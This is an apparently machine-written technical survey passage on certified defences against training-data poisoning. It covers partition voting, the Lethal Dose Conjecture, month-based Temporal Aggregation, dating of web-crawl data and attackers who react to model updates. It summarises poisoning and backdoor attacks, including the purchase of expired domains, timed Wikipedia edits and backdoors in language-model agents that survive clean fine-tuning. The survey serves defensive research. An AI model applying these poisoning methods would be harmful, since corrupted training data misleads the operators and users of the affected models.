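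As it searches, the solver keeps track of the most damaging attack found so far and a proven limit on the damage any attack could do. When that attack's damage equals the limit, the solver has found the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate.

The problems solved so far are very small. All the models were linear, and each problem had a limit of one hour on eight processor threads.

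| Dataset | Training samples | Features | Attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iris (two flower species) | 80 | 4 | replace up to 8 samples |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 | 10 | shift up to 50 target values by up to 0.5 |
| Halfmoons (two interleaved half-circles) | 100 | 9 | flip labels |

On Halfmoons, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack for up to five flipped labels, but not for six or more. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100 and about 1.2 billion ways to choose six. On Diabetes, the worst attack made the training loss swing up and down instead of settling.

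Sosnin and colleagues report that existing incomplete methods certified an accuracy of 0% in all of these settings. They attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in the earlier experiments. For Iris, each batch had 20 samples, so one poisoned sample made up 5% of a batch.

The exact problem quickly becomes unmanageable as training gets longer. The number of 0-or-1 variables grows in proportion to the number of steps, the batch size and the number of neurons, and solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables. A network with two layers of ten neurons, trained for 1,000 steps on batches of 100, would need around two million variables.

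*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) suggests a compromise for long runs. The solver handles only a window of recent steps at a time, starting from the weight bounds calculated for the beginning of that window.

### Updating without end

These methods suit continual updates well in some respects. When new data arrives, the operator can continue from the current intervals without retraining. The proof also allows $n$ poisoned samples in every batch, so the budget resets with each one. But an attacker who can choose when to send data could put all the poison in one batch, so a total budget for the whole run can be at most $n$. Watching the model between updates gives the attacker no advantage, because the bounds at each step already cover the worst permitted batch.

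The proof requires the honest samples to arrive in the same batches with and without the attack. In a stream, one extra email would push later emails into different batches. An operator could avoid this by closing each batch at a fixed time and bounding the effect of removing up to $n$ samples from it. Sosnin and colleagues give such a bound, and it needs no clipping. As with the outlier bound, the honest data also must not depend on what the model does.

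The widening is harder to avoid, because with the clipped update every interval grows by at least $2\alpha\kappa n/b$ per step, even if no attack takes place. With a learning rate of 0.01, $\kappa=1$ and a budget of 1% poison, that is 0.0002 per step, or a width of 2 after 10,000 steps. Intervals that wide would not determine the sign of a typical weight. In practice this would probably happen much sooner, since the figure leaves out the compounding seen in the one-weight example.

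Reducing the learning rate over time, as the experiments with Abstract Gradient Training did, makes this minimum growth logarithmic in the number of steps. But it also makes the model less and less able to learn from new data. The moving-average detector with unlimited memory had the same problem.

A more practical option is to reset the model regularly to trusted weights, where every interval has zero width, and fine-tune it again on recent data. This limits the number of training steps, and poison from before the recent window no longer affects the model. But the model also loses whatever it learned from the older data, and the guarantee holds only if the trusted weights are clean.

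For a model that never resets, the bound must account for how training corrects earlier errors. The one-weight example suggests that a permanent guarantee is possible when this correction is strong, and such long-run bounds exist for simple online linear learners. For deep networks, MIBP-Cert comes closest, but it solves two optimisation problems per weight at every update, which is infeasible for a model with billions of weights.

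## How much poison any defence can tolerate

The certificates described so far cover anything from a handful of poisoned samples to several thousand flipped labels. Part of that range comes from the tasks, since handwritten digits are much easier to learn than photographs. In their Lethal Dose Conjecture of 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed a limit for each task that would apply to every possible defence.

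### The conjecture

Suppose that even the best learner needs $n$ clean samples to classify a particular input reliably. According to the conjecture, no defence that trains on $N$ samples can then tolerate more than about $N/n$ poisoned ones.

More exactly, let $y_0$ be the most likely label of the input $x_0$. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean samples from which some learner predicts $y_0$ with a set probability, say 90%. Then for every learner $f$ and every $N$, there should be an attack that turns the clean dataset $D$ into a poisoned dataset $D'$ such that

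$$\Pr[f(D',x_0)=y_0]\le\frac{1}{\text{number of classes}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|D\,\triangle\,D'|\le C\,\frac{N}{n}.$$

Under this attack, the learner does no better than random guessing. The constant $C$ does not depend on $n$ or $N$, but its value is unknown. The attacker knows the distribution of the clean data and can insert and remove samples.

Suppose a training set has 50,000 samples, and a model needs 200 clean ones to get a particular input right. If 250 samples are poisoned, a random draw of 200 contains one poisoned sample on average, and only about 37% of such draws are clean. With 25 poisoned samples, about 90% of draws are clean, so a defender can still rely on the result that most draws agree on.

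The limit applies to one input at a time, because some inputs are much harder than others. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a dataset with thousands of handwritten digits. After just two training digits were relabelled, a linear classifier could fit the training labels and read a particular test "0" as a "4". The paper also proves that finding the smallest number of label flips that makes this possible is NP-complete, so an exact answer is infeasible to compute for most large datasets. Even an approximate rule based on $n$ would therefore be useful.

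### Two tasks with proofs

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for two artificial tasks. In one, there are $k$ kinds of input and $k$ labels, and each label belongs to exactly one kind. It is as if a perfect feature extractor had already sorted photographs into ten piles, and the learner only had to find out which label belongs to each pile.

A single labelled cat tells the learner which pile contains the cats. Without one, the learner can name that pile only by elimination, and if another pile also has no label, it has at most an even chance of choosing the right name. For ten piles, the proof shows that the learner needs at least eight samples to be right 90% of the time. In general, the number of samples needed, $n$, grows in proportion to the number of piles, $k$.

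An attacker can swap two labels in the training data, so that every cat is labelled "dog" and every dog "cat". The learner then labels cats correctly only as often as it would have labelled them "dog" if trained on clean data. With $k$ classes, the attacker can always choose a second label for which this happens at most $1/k$ of the time. If the classes are equal in size, the swap relabels $2N/k$ of the $N$ samples, which is a fifth of the data when there are ten classes.

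The proof has to exclude learners that ignore their training data, because a program that always answers "cat" is immune to poisoning and still correct whenever the right answer is "cat".

In the other task, the learner must memorise every answer, because the label of each of the $m$ inputs gives no information about the other labels. For example, 1,000 employees might be assigned at random to ten offices. A learner that has seen where Dana works can repeat it, and otherwise it has to guess. If each observation gives the office of a random employee, the learner needs about 2,200 observations to name Dana's office correctly with 90% probability.

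The attacker deletes every observation of Dana, which takes $N/m$ deletions on average. With 100,000 observations, that is 100 deletions, or 0.1% of the data. $N/n$ is about 45, so the attack takes a little over twice $N/n$ deletions. The learner needs far more clean data than with the ten piles, and the attacker needs far less poison.

### Noisy labels

Both tasks have noise-free labels. Wang and colleagues also cite a third task as support, in which the points in each class follow a normal distribution. They proved that a learner needs at least on the order of $k/\Delta$ samples, and that an attacker can succeed by poisoning a share of about $\Delta/k$, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly the two nearest classes differ. But this is only a lower bound on $n$. If learning takes many more samples, $N/n$ is smaller than the number of samples their attack poisons, and the conjecture does not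 follow.

A simple calculation suggests that this gap matters. Suppose one million identical emails arrive, and users mark slightly more than half of them as spam. The learner has to predict the majority label.

| Share marked "spam" | Samples needed for 90% reliability ($n$) | $N/n$ | Lead of "spam" in one million labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 163 | 6,100 | 100,000 |
| 51% | 4,100 | 240 | 20,000 |
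| 50.5% | 16,400 | 61 | 10,000 |

A learner that counts labels gives the right answer until the attacker has made roughly the number of insertions and removals shown in the last column. This number is 16 times $N/n$ in the top row and 164 times $N/n$ in the bottom row. The ratio grows as the labels get noisier, so no single constant $C$ can cover every case, and the conjectured limit appears to be too low for noisy labels.

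Later theorems about average error also separate the two situations. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) considers an attacker who knows the test input and replaces a share $\eta$ of the training samples. It proves that, with noise-free labels, the best achievable error on the hardest data is proportional to $d\eta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available models can label in every possible way. In the memorisation task with two labels, $d$ equals $m$, so poisoning a share of about $1/m$ can do serious damage, as the conjecture predicts. A linear classifier with 100 features has a VC dimension of 101, so at 1% poison $d\eta$ is about 1 and the theorem gives no useful guarantee for the hardest data.

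The unavoidable extra error is larger when labels are noisy. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that it is of order $\sqrt{d\eta}$, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, 1% poison with $d=1$ adds 10 percentage points of error, instead of one without label noise. A learner must randomise its answers to reach this rate. When a label is nearly a coin toss, an attacker who knows the next outcome can make a deterministic majority vote wrong every time, which pushes the error towards 100%.

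These theorems concern averages over test inputs, so they neither prove nor refute the conjecture for individual inputs.

The conjecture may also exaggerate the danger from attackers who only want to lower overall accuracy. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the poison needed to change one prediction may differ from the poison needed to change another, so a single poisoned dataset may not change both. Many attackers also cannot remove samples, only insert them. On CIFAR-10, a partition vote among 500 models certifies nothing at 0.5% poison, yet the strongest known insertion-only attack on overall accuracy, using 3% poison, lowered an ordinary network's accuracy only from 95% to 81%. Stronger attacks may exist, but the gap between what the defence certifies and what known attacks achieve is large.

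### Why partition voting comes close to the limit

If the conjecture holds for a task, Levine and Feizi's partition vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. The defender splits the $N$ samples into $N/n$ partitions of $n$ samples each and trains a base model on each partition. If three quarters of the base models choose the right class and the rest all choose the same wrong one, the right class leads by half of all votes. Each poisoned sample can reduce that lead by two votes, so the certified radius is about $N/(4n)$, compared with the conjectured limit of $C\,N/n$.

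With 50,000 samples and $n=200$, this gives 250 partitions and a radius of about 62. A better way of combining models might double or triple the radius, but could not make it grow faster than $N/n$.

This argument requires base models that learn as efficiently as possible, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It also assumes partitions of size $n$, but smaller partitions are better when labels are very noisy. In the spam example, a vote among a million models that each repeat one label certifies robustness to about half as much poison as the best learner can tolerate.

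If the conjecture is right, the way to strengthen a defence is to use a learner that needs less data. Wang and colleagues tested this in the augmentation experiment mentioned earlier, using AutoAugment, a set of preset recipes for altering training images. With AutoAugment, models needed half as much data to reach the same accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a quarter to a third as much on the GTSRB traffic signs. Wang and colleagues then increased the number of partitions until the base models were about as accurate as before. At similar certified accuracy, the vote tolerated twice as much poison on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as much on GTSRB.

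The new base models also trained for longer and with smaller batches, so augmentation may not explain the whole gain. On CIFAR-10, a recipe designed for ImageNet worked about as well as the one designed for CIFAR-10.

The result is useful in practice but weak evidence for the conjecture. If each model needs half as much data, the defender can have twice as many voters, and the voting formula alone doubles the radius. The experiment does not test whether some other defence could do much better.

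Wang and colleagues also examined certified nearest-neighbour classifiers, which tolerated much more poison on CIFAR-10 than the partition vote when low accuracy was acceptable. These classifiers compare images through hand-designed features that describe the directions of edges. When they gave the base models of a partition vote the same features, the vote became about as robust. The advantage had come from a learner that needed less data, as the conjecture would suggest.

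### Facts learned from one or two observations

People often want an updated model to learn a new fact from a single mention. Wang and colleagues do not discuss continual learning, but their theory for the memorisation task implies that a fact learned this way can have almost no certified protection against poisoning.

Suppose an assistant answers that Dana works in Paris, then receives a message that she has moved to Lyon and updates its answer. If one true message can change the answer, one false message could have done so too, so the certified radius of "Paris" was zero. The radius of "Lyon" is also zero, because removing the message about Lyon brings back the old answer.

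More honest observations let a defence tolerate more poison, but only in proportion to their number. Suppose $c$ honest messages place Dana in Lyon and an attacker adds $c$ messages placing her in Oslo. The same dataset would result if Oslo were true and the attacker had added the messages about Lyon. A deterministic learner gives the same answer in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one of them. So no learner can certify both answers against $c$ added messages.

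| Honest observations of the fact | Largest radius any learner can guarantee for every answer | Radius of a partition vote if uninformed models abstain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 or 1, depending on ties |
| 10 | 9 | 4 or 5 |
| 100 | 99 | 49 or 50 |

The last column assumes that every observation falls into a different partition. It also overstates how well the vote performs, because models that have not seen the news usually do not abstain. If 100 base models all learned "Paris" from older data, one message about Lyon changes one vote. The ensemble still answers "Paris", with a certified radius of about 49, and it takes about 50 honest messages to correct it. Any certificate with radius $r$ rules out a change caused by $r$ new samples, whether they are malicious or true.

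Collecting more data doesn't help if it mostly adds new facts. A million observations of 500,000 unrelated facts provide an average of only two per fact. This may also explain why Souly and colleagues needed nearly the same number of documents to poison small and large language models, since extra clean text that never contains the trigger provides no evidence against the planted behaviour.

The argument assumes that nothing else in the data indicates which observation is true. Real facts are often connected, though, and if the data also includes the fact that Dana's whole team has moved to Lyon, that is evidence against the message about Oslo. An operator can also check where a message came from. Any certificate that relied on such connections or checks would hold only if they were sound.

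A similar ambiguity limits models that learn whole tasks in sequence. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* covers methods that fit each new task while penalising large moves away from the previous weights. If an attacker poisons a fixed share of all tasks and can shift the data in a consistent direction, in some cases no such method is guaranteed to approach the best possible error, because a poisoned shift can look exactly like a real change in the data. There is also no such guarantee against attacks that add only random noise, if the noise may grow with the number of tasks.

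Defence is possible if the attacker can poison only a fixed number of tasks, however long learning continues. The proposed method compares the last two weight updates, cancelling the influence of everything earlier, and rejects a task that changed the weights abnormally. Under the theorem's conditions, the model's average error then still converges, but the theorem does not certify individual predictions made during learning.

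### Partition voting on a million images

Most tests of partition voting used small datasets. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) tested it on ImageNet reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes.

The base models were made smaller because each one learns from only part of the data. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the layer's width. Dividing every width by $\sqrt{k}$ therefore cuts one model's computation to about $1/k$, so running $k$ narrow models takes about as much computation as running one wide model. With 16 partitions, the base width of the ResNet-50 fell from 128 to 32.

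Top-1 accuracy in the table is the usual measure. Top-100 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the 100 highest-ranked. Training and prediction times are for one GPU. The last column is calculated from the voting formula.

| Base models | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images | Top-1 accuracy | Top-100 accuracy | Largest possible radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
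| 1 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s | 52.5% | 97.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | 26.6 s | 35.9% | 92.7% | 1 |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 s | 32.1% | 92.0% | 2 |
| 7 | 3.0 hours | 44.7 s | 26.0% | 88.7% | 3 |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 56.0 s | 23.6% | 86.9% | 4 |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s | 18.3% | 83.2% | 8 |

Training the whole ensemble was faster than training the single model, though in theory it should have been 16 times faster with 16 partitions, since each narrow model also sees only a sixteenth of the images. Prediction should have taken no longer than with the single model but took almost six times as long. Wang and Feizi explain that some parts of the network, such as the final layer that scores 1,000 classes, shrink only in proportion to the width and become the bottleneck. Wider networks or tasks with fewer classes should benefit more.

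Accuracy is the bigger problem. Splitting the training data into sixteen partitions lowered top-1 accuracy by 34 percentage points, yet the vote can certify a prediction against at most eight poisoned images out of 1.28 million. Voting did little to make up for weak base models, raising top-1 accuracy only 3 to 8 points above that of a single base model, a far smaller gain than on MNIST.

Wang and Feizi therefore suggest choosing $k$ by training single models on smaller and smaller parts of the data until their accuracy falls below what the application needs. The number of partitions, $k$, is then the size of the dataset divided by the size of the smallest sufficient part. This is the conjecture's $N/n$, with $n$ measured for a real learner instead of the best possible one. It is also quick to find, since one of the 16 base models took 0.2 hours to train.

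A model trained on a seventh of the images reached 81.2% top-100 accuracy and one trained on a ninth reached 77.3%, so for a target of 80% the rule gives seven partitions. Seven is cautious, because even the vote among 16 models reached 83.2%. For a target of 50% top-1 accuracy, the rule allows no partitioning, because a model trained on a third of the images reached only 32.9%.

Partition voting again weakened attacks far larger than it could certify against. Wang and Feizi planted a backdoor by putting a black square on some training images and changing their labels to one chosen class. With a one-pixel square on 3,843 images, the attack worked on 81% of test images against the single model but only 2% against 16 partitions. Partition voting was much less effective against a 16-by-16 square. It cut the success rate from 70% to 23% with 32 poisoned images, but the rate stayed at 97% with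 384.

On average, each base model trains on the same share of poisoned images as the single model would, but on fewer of them. If there are only a few, a model may memorise them without learning to react to the square in new images. Partitioning would not weaken an attack whose success depended only on the share of poisoned images.

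## Monthly model updates with dated training data

Partition voting guarantees that a prediction will stay the same if no more than a certain number of training samples are poisoned. That limit applies to the whole training set, however long the operator took to collect it. If the operator keeps adding data, an attacker can keep adding poisoned samples, and the total may eventually exceed the limit.

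Suppose that 500 models vote unanimously for a class that would lose a tie. The radius is 249, so an attacker who inserts one sample a day reaches it in 249 days, even if thousands of clean samples also arrive every day. The clean data makes the base models more accurate, but with $k$ fixed, the maximum radius stays at $k/2$ as the dataset grows. A maximum of 250 is 0.5% of 50,000 samples, but only 0.05% of 500,000.

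The operator can raise $k$, but going from 500 partitions to 501 moves 99.8% of the samples to a different partition, and going to 1,000 splits every partition in two. Either change requires retraining every model. If partitions stay at 100 samples each, the ceiling rises by one for every 200 new samples, which keeps pace with an attacker who supplies less than 0.5% of the stream. But each prediction then requires running a growing number of models.

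### Updating one partition at a time

With $k$ fixed, small updates require little retraining, because Levine and Feizi's hash assigns each new email to one partition and the operator retrains only that partition's model. The guarantee holds after any number of updates as long as the total amount of poison stays within the radius. Large updates require nearly full retraining, since 1,500 new samples spread at random over 500 partitions affect about 95% of the models.

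*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) used the same kind of isolation to delete data when users withdraw it. Splitting the data into shards saved time only when there were fewer than three deletions per shard. The method also divided each shard into slices, trained on them in turn and saved the weights before each new slice. To delete a record, the operator returns to the last weights saved before the model trained on it. With 20 shards of 50 slices, eight deletions from a dataset of purchases took less than a quarter of the time of retraining from scratch. On ImageNet, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times as fast as retraining, and top-5 accuracy fell by 19 percentage points.

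Slices could also spare the operator of a partition vote from retraining each affected model from scratch. If every sample has a reliable date, the operator can treat each month's data in a partition as a slice, sort it and continue training from the saved weights. The result then depends only on which dated samples the partition contains, not on their order of arrival. One poisoned sample still affects only one vote, provided that the attack does not change the dates of honest samples.

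### One model updated in sequence

Operators of large language models can save computation by updating one model instead of repeatedly retraining from scratch. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to three billion parameters on 114 monthly web crawls in sequence. Models that had older data mixed into each update performed nearly as well as a series of models retrained from scratch every two years, and took 2.6 times less computation to train.

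With this way of updating, poison in month 3 changes the weights that month 4's training starts from, and so on. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that every later update depends in some way on every earlier training point. The poison could have reached every part of the current model, so there are no clean votes to count.

Clean updates may not remove the poison in practice either. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) fine-tuned backdoored agents on thousands of clean samples, and the backdoors still worked over 90% of the time on one benchmark and every time on another. The original poisoning was very heavy, though, at 50% and 25% of the training data.

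*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) used a poisoning rate of only 0.1%. With one of its two poison designs, backdoors planted in pretraining survived three stages of further training on clean data in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each test allowed 32 attempts, so these results do not show how often the backdoor would work on a single try.

### Budgets measured in months

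Wang and Feizi, who also ran the ImageNet experiments in the previous section, proposed a different budget in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*. It sets no limit on the number of poisoned samples. Instead, it uses the date of each sample to measure an attack in two ways:

- Earliness is how long ago the attack began.
- Duration is how long the attack lasted, from the first poisoned sample to the last.

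In the examples below, duration and earliness are in whole months, including the first and the last. If an attacker poisons data from March through May, the duration is three months. For a model trained on data through August, the earliness is six months.

During the attack, the attacker can insert, change or remove any number of samples, so thousands of fake accounts give no extra advantage. The attacker can also watch the deployed model and adapt, as long as the honest data does not change in response. The proof requires every poisoned sample to be dated within the months of the attack, so the method assumes that attackers cannot forge timestamps outside that period.

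In the defence, Temporal Aggregation, each base model's training data is selected by date. Each month, the operator trains one new base model on the latest $n$ months of data and leaves the older models unchanged. With $n=3$, the August model is trained on data from June, July and August. The latest $k$ models vote on each prediction.

### Why the vote is safe

Number the months so that model $i$ trains on months $i-n+1$ to $i$.

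Suppose first that the attack has an earliness of at most $\tau$. All the poison then dates from the latest $\tau$ months. Older models contain none of it, so at most the $\tau$ newest models can change their votes. Let $a_c$ be the number of votes for class $c$ among the other $k-\tau$ models. In the worst case, all $\tau$ newest models vote for the same rival $c'$. Class $c$ is still certain to win if, for every rival,

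$$a_c\ \ge\ a_{c'}+\tau+\mathbb{1}[c'<c].$$

The last term is 1 if the rival would win a tie. The value of $n$ makes no difference here, because also training a model on older data does not give it any data from later months.

Suppose the attack lasts at most $\tau$ months but could have begun at any time. If it covers months $s$ to $s+\tau-1$, the first model to train on poisoned data is model $s$. The last is model $s+\tau+n-2$, whose oldest month of training data is the final month of the attack. The poison can therefore reach $m=\tau+n-1$ models in a row.

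The operator does not know $s$, so the check must cover every run of $m$ consecutive models. For each run, the operator leaves those models out, counts the remaining votes and applies the condition above with $m$ in place of $\tau$. If the condition holds for every run, no attack of that duration can change the prediction.

When 24 models agree, leaving out $m$ of them leaves $24-m$ votes for the prediction. This is enough if $24-m\ge m$, so up to 12 models may change:

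| Months of data per model ($n$) | Largest certified earliness | Largest certified duration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 12 months | 10 months |
| 6 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 12 | 12 months | 1 month |

Every figure is one month lower if ties go against the prediction.

Earliness is easier to certify than duration, because the operator knows which models the poison could have reached. It is therefore useful as a separate measure, even though an attack that began ten months ago cannot have lasted longer than ten months.

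The earliness proof also works for a single model updated in sequence, if the operator keeps the old versions and takes a vote over their predictions. Version $i$ depends only on data up to month $i$, whatever the training method. A unanimous vote among the last 24 monthly versions is therefore safe against any attack that began in the last 12 months. Duration has no comparable guarantee, because a single poisoned month affects every later version.

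### News headlines and outdated models

To test the method, Wang and Feizi built a benchmark that imitates a service with continuous data collection and regular model updates. It contains 191,939 news headlines from 71 months, and the models predict each headline's category. The baseline accuracy is 54.09%.

With $n=1$, a base model learns from about 2,700 headlines on average. If $k=24$ too, the largest possible certificate covers 12 months of poisoned data, or about 32,000 headlines. A hash-based vote among 24 models could certify against at most 12 poisoned headlines.

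Votes on such a hard task will often be split, and the certificate then depends on which models disagree. The next table gives examples for 24 models with $n=1$. In each example, all the dissenting models choose the same rival, and ties go to the winner.

| Models that vote for the rival | Vote | Largest certified earliness | Largest certified duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 to 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
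| Every fourth, counting back from the newest | 18 to 6 | 8 months | 8 months |
| The ten newest | 14 to 10 | 12 months | 2 months |
| The ten oldest | 14 to 10 | 2 months | 2 months |

Changes in the news tend to produce the pattern in the last row. When a new politician becomes prominent, recent models learn to classify headlines about them, but older models were trained on data that didn't include the name. The vote is correct, but it is certified against only two months of poisoned data.

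If only the 14 newest models voted, the certificate in the last row would rise to seven months, because the outdated models would no longer count against the prediction. But for a subject that has not changed, the same cut would lower the certificate from 12 months to seven, because the older models it removes are still right.

Li and colleagues found that how quickly old data loses its value varies a great deal. They compared updating a model on only the newest month of data with updating it on equal shares of every month so far. The table gives each method's log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, minus that of a model trained on all months together. Lower is better, and each model was scored on text from the month it had just reached.

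| Test material | Newest month only | Equal share for every month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documentation for PyTorch, released in 2016 | −0.002 | 0.119 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.087 |
| Documentation for NumPy, released in 1995 | 0.070 | 0.038 |
| Mathematics answers on Stack Exchange | 0.030 | −0.025 |

These were single models trained on mixed data, so the numbers do not apply directly to a vote. Still, they suggest that two years of monthly models would be a poor choice for questions about new software but a reasonable one for mathematics.

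### A little poison every month

An attacker who inserts one sample a month for two years reaches all 24 models with just 24 samples. Temporal Aggregation then gives no certificate, although a hash-based vote among 50 models could cover an attack of this size. A limit on samples and a limit on time protect against different attackers:

| Attack | Poisoned samples | Covered by a budget of 249 samples? | Covered by a budget of 12 months? |
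| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace all the data from one month | Thousands or more | No | Yes |
| Insert one sample a month for two years | 24 | Yes | No |
| Insert one sample a day for two years | 730 | No | No |

An attacker who stops poisoning the data eventually loses influence under Temporal Aggregation. With $n=1$ and $k=24$, the model trained on a poisoned month leaves the vote after two years. In a dataset that only grows, the same poison would count against the sample budget permanently.

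Duration can also overstate the reach of an attack that comes in bursts. Poison in January of one year and September of the next has a duration of 21 months, but with $n=1$ it reaches only two models. The ordinary voting formula suits such attacks better, because each month is then a separate partition. A unanimous vote among 24 models is safe against any 12 poisoned months, whether or not they are consecutive.

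An operator could combine the two budgets by using a hash to split each month's data among several models. Each month would still have one vote, decided by a majority of its models. If a month has nine models and they all agree, changing its vote takes at least five poisoned samples. To overturn a unanimous result, the attacker has to change the votes of 13 of the 24 months, which takes at least 65 samples instead of the 13 needed with one model per month. But on the headline benchmark, each model would train on only about 300 headlines, so unanimous votes would be rarer.

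Later certificates still mostly count changes to the data. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* is the closest later work. It sets a limit on the number of poisoned tasks but does not certify individual predictions.

### Pages that return every month

Web pages are harder to date than headlines. An operator can use the month of the crawl, which an attacker cannot backdate if the operator stores each page as collected. But crawlers revisit old pages. In the crawls used in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026), only about 30% to 40% of the web addresses had never appeared in an earlier crawl. The dataset's creators had removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls.

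A page that an attacker plants once can therefore enter the training data month after month. If the crawler collects it in 13 different months, it can reach 13 models, enough to overturn a unanimous vote among 24. Measured by crawl date, the attack lasts at least 13 months, although the attacker worked for only a day.

Removing repeated pages also has drawbacks. Öncel and colleagues think repetition is the main reason five of their six models became better at questions about events from before the update period. Li and colleagues tried filtering out text that had appeared in an earlier month, with a fresh start every ten months. Their models improved slightly on Wikipedia, but the gap in log-perplexity on NumPy documentation grew from 0.038 to 0.088. Such a filter can also discard a page where only one important fact has changed.

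A filter that compares new pages with old ones can also invalidate a certificate, because it connects months that the proof treats as separate. Suppose an attacker publishes a near-copy of a widely used text in March. The filter may then discard legitimate pages that contain the text in September. The March attack would then change the September model too, so the certificate's count of affected models would be too low.

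### Backdated data

An operator who has trained one model a month for two years, and kept every model, does not need to worry much about backdating. New poison cannot enter a finished model, even if it is backdated. Backdating is more dangerous for an operator who wants to start voting now and trains the 24 models from an archive, because all of them then depend on the archive's dates.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply an attacker can replace images in an existing dataset. Some image datasets are published only as lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images. When a domain on the list expires, anyone can buy it and replace its images. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M. If an operator dated the images by the age of the list,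 newly poisoned images would be treated as old and used to train models that were meant to use only older data.

Cryptographic hashes can prevent this. The publisher records a hash of each image, and the user discards any image that no longer matches its hash. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined now support such checks. However, most changes to web images are probably not malicious. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed within roughly five months of its release, and the researchers found no evidence of an attack. A strict check would have discarded all of those images.

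A time budget works much better against another attack that the same researchers described. Wikipedia publishes regular snapshots, copying articles into each one in a predictable order. An attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied, and the edit stays in that snapshot permanently, even if an editor reverses it minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, far more than any sample budget described so far could cover. With $n=1$ and one snapshot per monthly model, the attack would affect only one vote, provided that editors had reversed the changes before the next snapshot.

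When the collection date is missing or uninformative, researchers have to estimate a page's age. *TiC-CLIP* (2023) compared crawl dates with true upload dates for 10,000 examples from the photo site Flickr and found a clear correlation. But crawls also collect old material, and *Dated Data* (2024) found that a 2023 crawl contains many versions of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) instead used the date when the Internet Archive first indexed each web address. This date was available for only about 65% of addresses and was sometimes many months late. Approximate dates are good enough for studying how language changes over time, but a certificate can fail if even one poisoned sample is dated before the attack. The first-indexed date is especially risky because it is tied to the address, not the text, so if an attacker takes over an old page,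 the new text gets the old date.

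## An attacker who reacts to each update

In most of the certificates described so far, the attacker can do all the work before training begins. A user of a deployed model can instead send one sample, see how the model changes and then choose the next. Bose and colleagues call someone who does this a dynamic attacker. In 2025 they published what they believe is the first general method for certifying a learner against one.

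### What watching the model adds

An attacker gains from watching the model only if something about its training is unpredictable. An attacker who knew every honest sample in advance, along with the learning rule and any random seeds, could simulate the run and work out the best poison beforehand. In a live stream, nobody knows what honest users will send next, so an attacker who can observe the model before choosing more poison has an advantage.

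*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) studies an attacker who sees the current weights and the next honest sample at each step, and can replace that sample for a penalty that depends on the size of the change. The attacker estimates the data distribution from the samples seen so far, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. If the stream draws from a finite set of points, the attacker's disadvantage from not knowing the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ observed samples, up to a constant. In a second version, the attacker uses reinforcement learning and doesn't need to know the rule that updates the model.

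The position of the poison in the stream also matters. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) studies an attacker who sees the entire stream in advance and can change a fixed number of samples. Attacks that took the order into account did significantly more damage than attacks that ignored it. Learners whose learning rate fell quickly were more vulnerable, probably because a few early samples then determine most of the model. Bose and colleagues cite this work as evidence that dynamic attackers are stronger, but it is better evidence that knowing the order helps an attacker, since the attacker in this study has no need to react.

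Some attacks can't construct the poison without the current weights. In *PACOL*, Liu and Ditzler (2023) attacked models that learn a series of image tasks, to make them forget an earlier one. The simple way is to add mislabelled images from the old task to the data for a new task. Their subtler attack makes small changes to images from the new task and leaves the labels correct. The attacker chooses changes that make these images move the weights in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled ones would have, and that direction depends on the current weights.

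### Limiting the long-run average loss

In Bose and colleagues' model, each new sample comes from the attacker with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise from a fixed distribution of clean data. The attacker sees the whole history of the weights and can send any point in an allowed set.

An attacker who reacts to each update faces a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices whose outcomes depend partly on chance. The state is the current weights $\theta$, the action is the poisoned sample $z$, and the learning rule produces the next weights $\theta'$. The attacker's reward at each step is the loss $\ell(\theta)$, and the attacker tries to maximise its long-run average.

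Finding the best strategy directly is usually infeasible because there are infinitely many possible weights. Theorem 1 avoids the search. Take any function $\lambda$ that assigns a number to each possible $\theta$. Then no dynamic attacker can push the long-run average loss above

$$B=\sup_{\theta,\,z}\Big\{\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')]-\lambda(\theta)\Big\}.$$

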